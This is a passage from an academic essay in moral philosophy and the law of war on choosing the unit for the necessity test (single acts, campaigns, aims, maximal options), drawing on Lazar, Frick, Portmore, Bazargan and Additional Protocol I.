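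Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object that such a rule contradicts itself. In their example, which Tarsney retells, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. Each may be a murderer or may not know what he is about to do, and the theory permits you to kill only murderers.

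Say the threshold is 5 percent, and each skier has an independent 4 percent chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 percent, so it seems you may not shoot both. Jackson and Smith then suppose that you are a good enough shot to kill both with one bullet. That looks like a single act with a 7.8 percent risk, which is over the threshold. It would be absurd if you were allowed to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

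Lazar's necessity test avoids the problem because it has no threshold of this kind. If killing an innocent skier counts as 50 units and killing a murderer as 1, shooting one skier comes to [2.96, 10] and shooting both comes to [5.92, 20], whether it takes one bullet or two. An absolutist cannot accept this solution, because under it saving enough lives can outweigh killing an innocent person. Tarsney thinks the solution gives up most of what made such theories distinctive.

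In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) argue that we can keep the threshold if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. The first skier can object that there is a 4 percent chance he is innocent, and so can the second. Nobody can object to the 7.8 percent chance that at least one of them is innocent, because that figure describes the pair, and the pair is not a further person whom you might wrong.

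Tarsney gets a similar result by counting choices. He suggests that if you can control each skier's fate independently, you face two choices, whether to kill the first and whether to kill the second, even if a single bullet would carry out both. The threshold applies to each choice, not to the pair. But if you can only shoot both skiers with one bullet or leave both alone, you face one choice, and its risk is 7.8 percent, which is above the threshold. So you may kill both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney admits is very counterintuitive. The appeal to individual objections seems better here, since neither skier's objection depends on whether you could have shot the other one separately.

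If we focus on individual objections, the natural unit is everything the laboratory does to one person. If its hundred experiments all endanger the same neighbor, she faces a 9.5 percent risk and can object to the total, even though each experiment is below the limit. If each endangers a different neighbor, nobody faces a risk of more than 0.1 percent.

### Dividing a policy by person

This way of counting becomes less attractive as the number of people grows. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses two cases devised by Michael Otsuka. In both, the government can avert a disaster either by causing one man, Bob Johnson, to lose a leg or by exposing each of 40 million Californians to a 1 in 40 million risk of death. In *Wheel*, a roulette wheel picks exactly one Californian to die. In *Guns*, each Californian has a gun aimed at them, controlled by its own randomizer,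 so there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person dies and a 26 percent chance that at least two do.

In both cases, the average number of deaths is one and each Californian faces the same risk. Otsuka thinks the government should sacrifice Bob's leg in *Wheel*, where someone is certain to die. But if we compare only individual risks, the government should spare his leg even there, because losing it seems far worse than the risk any one Californian faces.

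Steuwer accepts the risk to California in *Wheel*, but not in a third case, *Dust*, where a cloud will kill the one Californian with a particular genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that person is, but he or she is certain to die, so Steuwer thinks he or she has a full-strength objection. In *Wheel*, nothing has yet settled who will die. The verdict therefore depends on whether a risk comes from chance in the world or only from our ignorance, and it is often hard to tell which.

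Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) offers a general theory in which an act is right if one can justify it to each person. Frick assesses each person's complaints by their prospects before the act. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) describes one of Frick's main examples, in which a virus will kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but paralyze one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Frick divides the choice into a million gambles, one for each child, and finds the second vaccine better in every one. He therefore recommends it, although we should expect a thousand children to die.

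Rüger objects that this reasoning can justify sacrificing someone to spare others a much smaller harm. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you must choose whether he kills the one in the weakest box or permanently disfigures the other 25. If you know who is in the weakest box, then on Frick's view you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of dying, and Rüger sets the figures so that this gamble is better for everyone than a 25 in 26 chance of disfigurement. On Frick's view, you should then let the villain kill whoever is in the weakest box. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

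### Dividing a policy by stage

Frick also proposes a *decomposition test*, by which a policy is justified only if each successive stage can be justified to everyone affected when it is carried out. Suppose doctors could save the million children by drawing lots and performing fatal experiments on a thousand of them. Before the draw, each child faces a 0.1 percent risk of death, as with the second vaccine. After it, the doctors would have to kill particular children who now face certain death. They could not justify that stage to those children, so the policy fails the test.

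The decomposition test is an extra requirement on the parts of a plan, and passing it does not show that the whole plan is acceptable. The test can catch a terrible step in an otherwise attractive plan, but a hundred steps may each pass while their combined risk grows.

The test can also favor a more harmful plan. Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, likens it to planning around what one expects to do later, and gives a case where such planning goes wrong. Three people are inside closed suitcases, and nobody knows who is in which. A trolley will kill the two on the track unless you push the third off a footbridge to stop it. At noon, pushing is in everyone's interest, because it cuts each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three. By one o'clock, everyone will know who is on the footbridge. That person will have a decisive objection, so you would refuse to push.

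You could still push at one o'clock, just before the trolley arrives. If you push at noon instead, the two survivors will have to listen to the victim screaming for an hour and will suffer mild trauma. Someone who expects to refuse to push at one o'clock will push at noon, because otherwise two people would die. Waiting and then pushing would have caused the same single death without the trauma.

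By Lazar's test, pushing at noon is unnecessary, because the trauma it causes prevents no harm. A defender of the decomposition test could answer that pushing at one o'clock would be wrong, and that wrongful acts don't belong in the option set. But the person on the footbridge dies either way, so it would be strange to tell the survivors that they had to suffer because the less harmful way of saving them would have wronged that person.

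## Proposed rules for choosing the unit

How an act is described can often determine whether it counts as necessary. Suppose a guard sees a saboteur about to blow up a bridge and shoots her in the chest, although a shot to the legs would have stopped her just as surely.

| What the guard did | Compared with | Extra harm inflicted | Extra harm averted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot the saboteur | Holding fire | 8 | 12 | Passes |
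| Shot her in the chest | Shooting her in the legs | 5 | 0 | Fails |

The guard's single shot was necessary if we describe it as "shooting the saboteur" but unnecessary if we describe it as "shooting her in the chest". Philosophers call the chest shot and the leg shot *versions* of the act of shooting her, because he cannot do either without shooting her.

The problem of act versions comes from debates about utilitarianism, the theory that one should do whatever has the best consequences. Lars Bergström pointed out in *The Alternatives and Consequences of Actions* (1966) that the same act can be the best in one set of alternatives but not in another. Hector-Neri Castañeda, in *A Problem for Utilitarianism* (1968), derived a contradiction. Suppose the best thing to do is to warn the people in a building and then bomb it. Someone who ought to do both ought to give the warning. But if an act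 is obligatory only when it has better consequences than every alternative, then giving the warning and doing both must each have better consequences than the other. One can avoid the contradiction by comparing only acts that exclude one another, but there are many ways to list such acts, so Bergström's problem remains.

Using the most detailed description available is the obvious rule, and it works for the guard, but it causes problems when the harm is a risk. The more fully we describe an act, the closer each risk comes to zero or certainty. For example, throwing a grenade at an attacker is very dangerous for a bystander next to her, but the risk disappears if the description specifies exactly how the grenade is thrown and that the attacker's body blocks the blast. Lazar admits in a note to *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* that he is not sure how to choose the right description without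 being arbitrary.

His own test reduces the problem because it uses the evidence available to a reasonable person in the defender's place, who cannot foresee where the fragments will go. But two officers with the same evidence can still disagree about whether to test the necessity of a shot, a raid or a campaign.

### Necessary for what?

The verdict also depends on how we describe the goal. In a case from *Necessity and Other-Defence*, two people stand on separate trapdoors above crocodiles, each with a villain about to pull the lever. A rescuer can save only one of them. She must kill a villain to save the first, but need only break a villain's finger to save the second. The killing is necessary if her goal is to save the first person, but not if her goal is to save a life.

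Oberman (2020), in *Killing and rescuing*, defends the broader description. He holds that an opportunity to rescue different people from a different threat can make a killing unnecessary. In the abstract of a talk of the same title, he calls the implications radical, because a world with so much poverty and disease offers many opportunities for peaceful rescue. For example, a government that wanted to fight a war to save lives might first have to show that it could not save as many by providing vaccines.

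*Necessity and Other-Defence* rejects this for treating the two people on the trapdoors as interchangeable. The necessity test compares ways of achieving one end, and choosing between ends is a separate moral question. The rescuer may still have good reason to save the second person, but not because saving the first was unnecessary.

Hurka's restriction counts something as an alternative to war only if it is another way of achieving the war's own benefits. This also blocks Oberman's conclusion, but someone still has to list those benefits. Suppose a war to recover a province inflicts 40 units of harm and averts 60, or [40, 60], while talks that would recover most of the province come to [2, 40]. The war inflicts 38 more units than the talks to avert 20 more, so it fails the necessity test. If the government adds deterring other aggressors to the list, and only the war can avert those 25 units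 of harm, the war averts 45 more than the talks and passes.

*Proportionality and Necessity* discusses a real case, the Falklands War. Few people lived on the islands when Argentina invaded in 1982, and defending them may not have been enough to justify a war. Margaret Thatcher also argued that Britain had to resist aggression wherever it occurred, and Hurka thinks this appeal to deterrence may have done more to justify the war than defending the islands did.

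He does limit which goals a government may add. Deterrence and disarmament count only if the state already has a just cause that is serious enough by itself, so it cannot invoke them after a trivial wrong, such as when another state improperly imprisons one of its citizens. He also suggests that some benefits count only if they result from achieving the just cause. Stopping an aggressor from driving up the world oil price would count, but ending a recession through military spending would not.

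These limits exclude some convenient goals but still leave a government much choice. A rule for choosing the unit should reduce that choice, and philosophers have proposed several.

### Testing the war and each act

Traditional just war theory tests both the war and each act in it, and passing one test does not excuse failing the other. A pointless shelling is wrong even in a war fought for a good cause. The main advantage of this approach is that each test applies to people who can act on the result. Leaders decide whether to fight and know what diplomacy might achieve, while officers decide how to take a hill and know what is on it.

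The theory also keeps the two tests independent, so soldiers in an unjust war act permissibly if they obey the rules of conduct. McMahan explains the practical reason for this. No principle will stop people from fighting unjust wars, and most soldiers who fight in them think their cause is just. Telling them that they are allowed to fight within certain limits may restrain them more than telling them that almost everything they do is wrong.

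The tests are independent only if soldiers can pass the second without a just cause. The theory therefore measures an act's benefit by its military advantage, which either side can gain. McMahan objects that military advantage is only as good as the purpose it serves. Military advantage was good for the Nazis, but that cannot justify killing civilians, just as inheriting money does nothing to justify murdering a wealthy uncle.

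Hurka reaches the same conclusion. He argues that more harm to civilians would be permissible in a war against Nazi Germany than in the Falklands or Kosovo, because more was at stake. If an army has no just cause, nothing it does can be proportionate or necessary. The objection seems morally correct, although separate tests may still be the best way to restrain soldiers.

The traditional rule also tests the war and the individual acts within it, but not the strategy that connects them. A war may be better than peace, and each platoon's assault may be better than anything else that platoon could do, while the army's strategy is much worse than another it could have chosen. The war and the assaults would still pass, because neither test compares strategies.

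### Applying the principles of self-defense

Reductive individualists such as McMahan hold that the principles of individual defense govern every killing in war. McMahan's best argument, which Lazar quotes at length, uses a series of imagined cases. In the first, one person defends herself. In the next, two people defend themselves against a shared threat. In later cases, more people join in and coordinate more closely, until the violence is on the scale of a war. It is hard to say where in this series a new moral principle would come in. If none does, a person has the same rights against a foreign soldier as against a neighbor with a gun.

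This view permits judgments about whole wars. In his reply to Statman about Gaza, McMahan says his original argument applies the principles that govern the resort to war. But he holds that a war can be justified only in the way that individual acts of defense are.

Statman (2011) argues in *Can wars be fought justly?* that if every killing in war must satisfy the necessity condition, then most fighting is unjust. He says this requirement has much more radical implications than philosophers had appreciated.

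Killing a particular enemy soldier usually does little to win a war, which is one reason to share this worry. Lazar notes that a person who kills her attacker ends the threat he poses, whereas soldiers are mainly trying to defeat a state. Suppose victory would avert 20,000 units of harm, and killing one soldier asleep in his barracks raises the chance of victory by 1 in 10,000. The killing then averts 2 units on average. If the death of a liable soldier counts as 1 unit, the killing passes when compared with sparing him.

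But soldiers rarely know which of their enemies are liable. If there is a 20 percent chance that the sleeping man is not liable, and killing someone who is not liable counts as 10 units, the expected harm is 2.8 units and the killing fails the test. It would pass in a war to prevent a harm twice as great. With figures like these, testing each killing would still allow some wars, but it would rule out much of the killing that people usually accept in wars with less at stake.

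Lazar thinks this leaves reductive individualists with three unattractive options. They can apply the strict test to war and condemn most killing in it. They can apply a looser test everywhere and permit too much killing in ordinary life. Lazar prefers the third option, which is to apply the looser test only in war and so admit that different principles govern war and ordinary life.

Statman does too, and he bases the difference on *contractualism*. Here, that is the view that the rules for killing in war rest on an arrangement that the parties accept, often tacitly, because it is fair and benefits them all. He argues that this view makes the necessity condition more permissive about killing combatants. The sleeping soldier would be a legitimate target because of his role, and nobody would have to show that killing him in particular would help win the war.

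Hurka has a similar explanation of why soldiers' deaths count for less. He says volunteers give up their right not to be killed by enemy soldiers in a declared war, as boxers consent to punches that would be assault outside the ring.

However, many soldiers have not agreed to much. Hurka notes that the Iraqi troops defending Kuwait in 1991 were largely teenage conscripts. One could say that they accepted a soldier's role by not fleeing or going to jail, but Hurka also describes a softer view on which their deaths count for more than those of volunteers. In *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, Underwood (2019) reports that many philosophers now doubt that even volunteers give up their rights in this way when they fight for a just cause. Underwood, a US Army officer who fought in Baghdad in 2005, defends reductive individualism.

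Contractualism also does not justify harm to civilians near a target, who have not accepted such a role. It changes how strict the test is but not the test's unit, so an army could still kill far more enemy soldiers than its strategy required without any single killing breaking the rules.

### The campaign as a joint action

Lazar would test the campaign, because the people who fight it are acting together. He relies on an account of *joint action* by Pettit and Schweikard, whose standard examples include lifting a table together and singing in a choir. People act jointly on a plan acceptable to each of them if each one:

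1. intends or wants them to carry out the plan together;
2. therefore intends to do her own part;
3. believes that the others intend to do theirs;
4. intends to do her part because of that belief; and
5. believes, in common with the others, that all of these conditions hold.

Lazar thinks military campaigns meet these conditions about as clearly as anything does. Soldiers aim to defeat the enemy together, have sworn to follow lawful orders, and know that the others have sworn the same. A few may not care who wins, but he thinks it is enough that most do. Armies are probably also *group agents*, which have their own procedures for setting goals and assigning tasks and which persist even when all their members change.

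The case for his rule is that people who act together can choose between plans together, and that inflicting harm for no purpose is clearly wrong. Suppose a plan kills people whom another plan would have spared, but every participant passes an individual test. Without a joint test, we would have to call these deaths an unfortunate side effect for which nobody is at fault.

Lazar also claims that the joint test can replace the tests below it. In Multiple Threats, where the least harmful plan fails A's individual test, he says this test no longer applies to A. He is more cautious about soldiers, saying they must satisfy the collective test "at least also and perhaps only".

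The "perhaps only" does not excuse a platoon that burns down a house for fun during a well-planned campaign. An individual satisfies the collective test only if the harm he inflicts is part of a strategy that satisfies it, and burning the house is not part of the campaign's strategy.

This also means that testing the campaign does not by itself answer Statman. As the proof about wholes and parts showed, a campaign fails the test if it would have been better with one fewer killing, and nearly every campaign includes deaths that made no difference. A defender of Lazar's rule can reply that an army can choose only between plans it could order, and nobody can order troops to spare only those enemies whose deaths will turn out not to matter. That reply is reasonable, but it applies equally to a single soldier, who doesn't know which deaths will matter either.

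The boundary of the group is a more serious problem. During the Second World War, a British bomber crew belonged to a squadron, an air force, a country's armed forces and an alliance. All of these could count as acting jointly to some degree, and each had different alternatives. Bombing a German city might be the best plan open to the air force but a poor one for the alliance, which also had armies and navies. Lazar leaves open whether everything that soldiers do in a war is part of the group's action. Until someone settles that, a person who wants a particular verdict can get it by choosing the group instead of the description.

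One can also defend a joint test without saying that anyone acts as a group, as *Necessity and Other-Defence* does with a variation on a case of McMahan's. A careful driver's car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian, whose only defense is to destroy the car with a grenade, killing the driver. A third person is willing and able to puncture the tires, which would only injure the driver. If the pedestrian knows this, he should not throw the grenade, even though doing so is the least harmful defense he could carry out himself.

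The paper calls this *target-centred* necessity. The condition is meant to limit what the target suffers, so it should account for what other defenders are able and willing to do. If one person can stop an attack by inflicting 5 units of harm and another by inflicting 3, the first should leave it to the second. The rule has an exception for ignorance, so a pedestrian who could not know that help was coming may still defend himself.

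This weakens Lazar's case against reductive individualism. The driver's claim on the pedestrian is a matter of individual morality, and the two defenders might be strangers. Underwood replies similarly to Lazar's related argument about why armies must spare civilians, contending that appeals to collective action tacitly rely on individual morality. But the dispute matters less for choosing a unit than it seems, because both sides can hold that people who share a defensive aim should consider one another's options.

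### One verdict for each aim

*Morally Heterogeneous Wars* (Bazargan, 2013) proposes judging a war's *ultimate aims*, the aims that explain why a government went to war, instead of the war as a whole. Many wars have several such aims, and some may be just while others are not. A state might invade its neighbor both to stop a genocide and to annex territory rich in resources. If it doesn't need the territory to stop the genocide, Bazargan would judge each aim separately against conditions such as necessity and proportionality, and would not combine the results.

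Bazargan argues that a combined verdict cannot guide action. If we call the war just on the grounds that stopping the genocide matters more, we still have not shown that the state may annex anything. If we call it unjust because one of its aims is unjust, we have not shown that the state should stop protecting the victims. By that standard, one minor unjust aim would also put the Allies in the same category as the Axis. He compares the combined verdict to deciding whether someone has lived well enough to enter heaven, since she could pass that test without everything she did being permissible.

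In another of Bazargan's examples, a country defending itself against invasion also decides to free some of its own citizens, whom the invader has fairly tried and imprisoned for terrorism. The country could have defended itself and left the terrorists in prison, so its war should be compared with that option rather than with surrender, which would be much worse than the war. Bazargan is applying to aims the same reasoning that applies to a pointless act in a necessary war.

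His approach works particularly well when a war's aims change. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and by 1982 Iran had recovered all its lost territory. Saddam Hussein offered a ceasefire along the old border, but Ayatollah Khomeini refused and invaded Iraq to establish an Islamic republic there. The war ended in 1988 on the terms Hussein had offered six years earlier, after half a million people had died. If Iran was right to defend itself and wrong to invade, a single verdict on its whole war would hide one of these facts. McMahan responds that a war can stop being just partway through. Bazargan answers that this already divides the war by time, and that it would be arbitrary not to divide it by aim as well.

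The rule also prevents a government from combining separate aims by describing them as one. If a government says that its single aim is to annex two territories, and it has a right to only one of them, Bazargan counts two aims, because the government could pursue either without the other.

Aims are harder to separate when the same harmful act serves more than one of them. Suppose that sending an army into a country inflicts 20 units of harm. Once there, the army can free hostages, which averts 12 units, and destroy missiles, which averts 14, without doing any further harm. Neither aim alone would justify sending the army, but together they avert 26 units, more than the 20 inflicted. Bazargan accepts that some aims are just in combination but not alone, and he holds that separate verdicts can depend on one another without adding up to a verdict on the war. That is consistent, but a leader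 deciding whether to send the army still has to compare the total harm averted with the harm inflicted.

His rule also does not help when a war has only one aim, because someone must still decide whether to test the whole campaign or each raid and shot in it.

### The largest course under an agent's control

In *Opting for the Best* (2019), Douglas Portmore bases the unit on what an agent controls. A person's *maximal options* are the most complete courses of action she can settle by what she now decides and intends, including every detail under her control. *Maximalists* such as Portmore judge these courses first. A smaller act is then permissible if at least one permissible course includes it, and obligatory if every permissible course does.

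This solves the puzzle about the guard. He controls where he aims, so his maximal options include shooting the saboteur in the legs. Shooting her in the chest was impermissible, but shooting her was permissible because there was a permissible way to do it. This also removes Castañeda's contradiction. If every permissible course of action includes both warning the people in the building and bombing it, each of these acts is obligatory, and neither has to be better than doing both.

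The strongest argument for maximalism is that redescribing an act does not change what the agent controls. An officer cannot justify a strike by calling it part of a larger operation if she could order the rest of the operation without it. Maximalism also explains why a president who could end a war may not take the war as given when she approves a strike.

But permission for a loosely described act can be misleading. "You may bomb the station" can be true because bombing it after a warning is permissible, but a pilot who hears only those words might bomb it without one. An inquiry into whether the bombing was permissible should therefore assess the bombing as the pilot carried it out.

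The more serious objection is that people differ in self-control. Because Portmore accepts securitism, his view implies that a killing can be necessary because the agent lacks self-control, as with the impatient Defender who could not have made himself stay at his neighbor's door.

Brian Hedden's view makes options smaller still. In *Options and the Subjective Ought* (2012), he argues that a person's options are the decisions she can make now. He is concerned with people who don't know what they are able to do. A hiker who comes to a raging creek may not know whether she can ford it, but she can decide to ford it, and we can judge that decision by what is likely to follow. On this view, a government's option is the decision to start a war, never the war itself, and we judge that decision partly by the chance that the government will lose its nerve.

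The two views differ about Defender's options. Shooting Attacker comes to [8, 12] and guarding the door all night comes to [1, 12], but guarding it only until midnight averts nothing. Portmore counts the all-night watch as an option only if Defender can now ensure it. Hedden counts deciding to keep watch as the option, and its value depends on how likely Defender is to stay all night.

| Chance that he stays all night | Deciding to keep watch | Extra harm from shooting | Extra harm averted by shooting | Shooting |
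|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | [1, 8.4] | 7 | 3.6 | Fails |
| 20% | [1, 2.4] | 7 | 9.6 | Passes |

Hedden's version draws no sharp line between what Defender can and can't ensure, but it still makes killing easier to justify for a less reliable person. Both views therefore still need the earlier rule that an agent's expected failings may count against a harmful plan but never in favor of one.

The two views differ little for a long war. No government can guarantee today what it will do in five years, so both views treat most of the war as a consequence of what the government's leaders decide now. The leaders still have to count that consequence in full, including the soldiers they will endanger and the alternatives they will lose.

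### Two hard cases

The rules give different results for the two units outside the town, where each assault passes the act-level test but two blockades would have done less harm. The assaults clearly fail Lazar's rule, because the units are acting jointly and could have chosen a better plan. They also fail Bazargan's, because both serve the same aim, which two blockades would have achieved with less harm. The traditional tests would probably not reveal the mistake, since each assault passes and the war itself may be better than diplomacy.

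Reductive individualists will also miss the option of a joint blockade if each commander considers only what he can do himself. They can do better by adopting target-centred necessity. If each commander would blockade the town provided the other did, the assaults are unnecessary on the facts, but a commander who cannot know this may still storm his side.

For a maximalist, whether the assaults are permissible depends on who controls the two military units. A general in charge of both can order two blockades, so no course of action permissible for her includes the assaults. A commander of only one unit can't order the other to blockade, but if he has a radio, the courses of action he controls include calling the other commander before he attacks.

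The second case is a war whose later stages pass the necessity test only because the enemy will no longer negotiate. The rules mostly agree about whether to fight on, since a necessity test compares only the options that remain. They differ more about the first attack. An officer who tests that attack as a single act, and assumes that the later stages will follow, will find it necessary. Reductive individualists risk reasoning this way, although their view doesn't require them to assume that the later stages will follow.

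The traditional requirement of last resort prohibits the decision to attack, because it requires comparing the whole war with negotiation. It is much less useful to a general who takes over after the first stage, which is why Moellendorf proposed replacing it with a continuing duty to seek a diplomatic solution. Lazar's rule also prohibits the first attack, and it explains why the failure to negotiate still counts after a new general takes over. If an army or a state is a group agent, the same agent that failed to negotiate is still fighting.

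Bazargan's rule would need to state the time at which each verdict applies, as McMahan does. The rule can divide the Iran–Iraq war by aim because Iran's aim changed. In this war the aim stays the same and only the alternatives change, so the same aim fails the necessity condition before the first attack and passes it afterward.

Maximalism covers this case without any addition. Before the first attack, the government can still negotiate and can choose not to order the later stages, so it cannot defend the attack by saying that those stages will happen anyway. Once it can no longer negotiate, it can only fight on or stop.

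The most promising rule combines maximalism with Lazar's. It applies the necessity test to the largest course of action an agent can now settle, and it counts people who can settle a course together as one agent. The government must therefore compare its whole war with negotiation, and the two commanders, if they can communicate, must compare their joint assault with a joint blockade. A soldier who controls only where he aims must test each shot, because that is the largest course he can settle.

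## How law chooses the unit

The law of war mostly tests individual acts. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies its main rules to *attacks*, which it defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offense or defense. Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. Whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. They may not go ahead if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". They must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it.

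The article's third paragraph requires an attacker who could gain a similar military advantage from any of several targets to choose the one where an attack would endanger civilians least. Suppose an army wants to keep trains from reaching the front. If cutting the line in open country would stop them for about as long as bombing the station in the middle of a town, the army must cut the line.

This is a necessity test, but a narrower one than Lazar's. It ignores harm to enemy soldiers and compares only targets that offer a similar advantage. If bombing the station would stop the trains for ten days and kill fifty civilians, while cutting the line would stop them for six days and kill none, the duty probably doesn't apply. Lazar rejected thresholds because of cases like this. The ban on excessive harm and the duty to take feasible precautions might still protect the people at the station.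 But "feasible" and "possible" are vague, as Bohrer and Osiel point out in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, and lawyers disagree widely about how much they require.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats precautions and proportionality as separate conditions. Incidental harm to civilians is lawful only if the attackers took all feasible precautions and did not expect the harm to be excessive. Both conditions apply to each attack, so whether the harm is lawful can depend on where one attack ends and the next begins.

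### The attack "as a whole"

When they ratified the Protocol, several states, including Britain, Germany, Italy, Canada and Australia, declared that they would judge military advantage from the attack "considered as a whole", not only from isolated parts of it. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has similar wording. It makes launching an attack a war crime if the attacker knows that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive in relation to the "overall" military advantage anticipated.

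Lawyers often illustrate the point with a diversion. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies also bombed the area around Calais so that the Germans would expect the invasion there. Suppose such a diversion inflicts 4 units of harm on civilians, and the landing averts 40 units if the enemy is misled but only 25 if not. The diversion averts 15 units by making the landing more effective. Someone who considers only the damage to the targets near Calais will miss this benefit and see 4 units of harm inflicted for almost nothing. An act-level test that takes the landing as given would include the 15 units, provided that it covers the diversion's effects wherever they occur.

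The declarations could permit much more than diversions, because they broaden what counts as advantage without mentioning the harm. For example, a campaign of ten raids might avert 50 units of harm, 5 per raid, while each raid inflicts 20 units on civilians.

| Comparison | Harm inflicted | Harm averted | Verdict under the one-for-one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One raid's harm with that raid's benefit | 20 | 5 | Fails |
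| The campaign's harm with the campaign's benefit | 200 | 50 | Fails |
| One raid's harm with the campaign's benefit | 20 | 50 | Passes |

Every raid passes under the last comparison, because the same 50 units of benefit justify all ten. Avoiding this requires measuring harm and benefit over the same unit of assessment, whatever that unit is.

Even then, a wasteful attack can go unnoticed when it is judged together with useful ones, as in the earlier example, where the surplus from two good operations masked a bad one. The Protocol prohibits one version of this: commanders may not treat several clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target and bomb the whole area.

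Commentators also limit how large "the whole" can be. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which Bohrer and Osiel quote, excludes strategic objectives and requires an advantage that is "substantial and relatively close". In *Strategic Proportionality* (2020), Lubell and Cohen accept that an attack can mean an entire operation but not the entire war. Some states and writers want to count preventing soldiers' capture as a military advantage because of its effect on public morale, but Lubell and Cohen think this stretches the idea too far. On this view, the committee that reviewed the Belgrade raid could treat it as part of an attack on a command network, but could not have weighed the deaths in the studio against the end of repression in Kosovo.

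### When lawful attacks add up

If the largest unit the law judges is a single operation, nobody has to assess the operations together. In 2014, a seven-week Israeli campaign in Gaza killed more than 2,100 Palestinians. Critics took the number of civilian deaths as evidence that Israel had broken the rule of proportionality. Israel replied that each operation had complied. By Lubell and Cohen's account, Israel's position was that the law of war did not require anyone to assess the total.

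The total harm of a war could be excessive even if the harm from each attack was not, partly because lawyers measure an attack's benefit in military advantage rather than harm averted. Australia and New Zealand declared that this advantage includes the security of the attacking forces. A strike that protects an invader's camp from shelling therefore offers a clear military advantage, even though the camp is in danger only because of the invasion. A hundred such strikes could all be lawful without contributing anything to the case for the war.

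Another reason is that some harm comes from a series of attacks rather than from any single one. Lubell and Cohen cite mental illness, which often results from long exposure to war, and the cholera epidemic in Yemen that followed the Saudi-led coalition's airstrikes and blockades. The problem is likely to grow, since armed forces increasingly fight in densely populated areas (Gillard 2018, *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*).

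The law on the resort to force applies to a much larger unit, requiring a state that uses force in self-defense to satisfy necessity and proportionality, but it does not always test a war's total harm. Lubell and Cohen explain that many lawyers apply these conditions only when a war begins, before anyone knows how many people it will kill. States also do not generally have to meet them when they fight rebels on their own territory. Yoram Dinstein, a leading authority on self-defense, holds that once a full-scale war is under way, the defending state may destroy the enemy's army "regardless of the condition of proportionality".

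### Proposals to count the total

In 2000, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided *Kupreškić*, a case about the massacre of Muslim villagers at Ahmići in Bosnia. The judges remarked that, under existing law, repeated attacks might be unlawful because of their cumulative effect, even if the legality of each one alone was unclear. Later that year, the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing rejected a broad reading of this remark, saying that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely because there are many of them.

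"Cumulative" can mean two things here, and one would change the law more than the other. In the first sense, an attacker counts earlier harm as a fact about the people he is about to endanger. Just Security's *Cumulative Civilian Harm in Gaza* (2025) reports that only 20 of Gaza's 36 hospitals were still partly working, so an attack that wounded the same number of people as one before the war could be expected to kill more of them. The essay also argues that each forced evacuation harms families more than the last, and that the duty of constant care requires commanders to know what a population has already suffered. A test of individual acts can include all of this. Diamond and van Benthem similarly examine how far constant care, proportionality and the general protection of civilians already cover cumulative mental harm.

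Alternatively, an attacker could keep a running total of deaths and stop when it became too high. This resembles the Quota View of moral sunk costs and would require new law. The Just Security essay seems to favor some of this, since it objects that judging each decision separately can shield an unlawful operation from scrutiny. It cites Belize's argument to the International Court of Justice that a state could commit genocide through a series of attacks that each complied with the law of war. Lawyers already treat a pattern of conduct as evidence of genocidal intent, but no comparable rule makes them consider the pattern when they assess proportionality.

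Lubell and Cohen propose such a rule, called *strategic proportionality*. Throughout a war, the overall harm that leaders expect must not outweigh the legitimate strategic aims they expect to achieve. The rule would bind every party, including rebels, in every kind of armed conflict. Leaders would apply it when they decide to fight, when they authorize weapons such as cluster bombs or approve new targeting policies, and continually during the war. Political leaders and the high command would be responsible, because soldiers cannot know enough to judge the whole war.

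They propose that law adopt this rule, and point to wars that states ended without winning. The United States left Vietnam in 1973 after heavy casualties on both sides, and Israel left Lebanon in 2000 after 18 years. These examples are weak evidence of a legal principle, since governments also abandon wars because their own soldiers are dying and voters want the war to end. The rule is also hard to apply to aggressors, whom it covers as well as defenders. By McMahan's reasoning about military advantage, an aggressor's aims cannot justify any harm to civilians, so it is unclear what an aggressor should weigh. The rule might still be useful as a restraint, as the rules for attacks are.

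Weighing a campaign's total harm against its aims would also leave open whether that harm was necessary. The total may be acceptable for those aims and still be far greater than under another plan that would have worked as well. Article 57 would rule out the more harmful plan only if the difference between the plans showed up in individual attacks.

Bohrer and Osiel would vary the test with the level of the decision-maker. They ask how far an army may endanger civilians to protect its own soldiers, and they argue that every earlier answer went wrong by applying one standard to everyone from the president to the private. In one of their cases, a commander has to capture a town from which the enemy is firing mortars at her country. Bombing from the air would endanger the town's residents. Sending soldiers from house to house would endanger the soldiers and, because it would take longer, the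 people under mortar fire.

At this operational level, Bohrer and Osiel think the commander has considerable discretion, as long as her soldiers accept some real risk to protect civilians. Soldiers carrying out her orders have less discretion and should protect civilians as much as they can without disobeying lawful orders, abandoning the mission or taking suicidal risks. National leaders may consider wider aims, including the threat to their forces, but they answer to the law on the resort to force.

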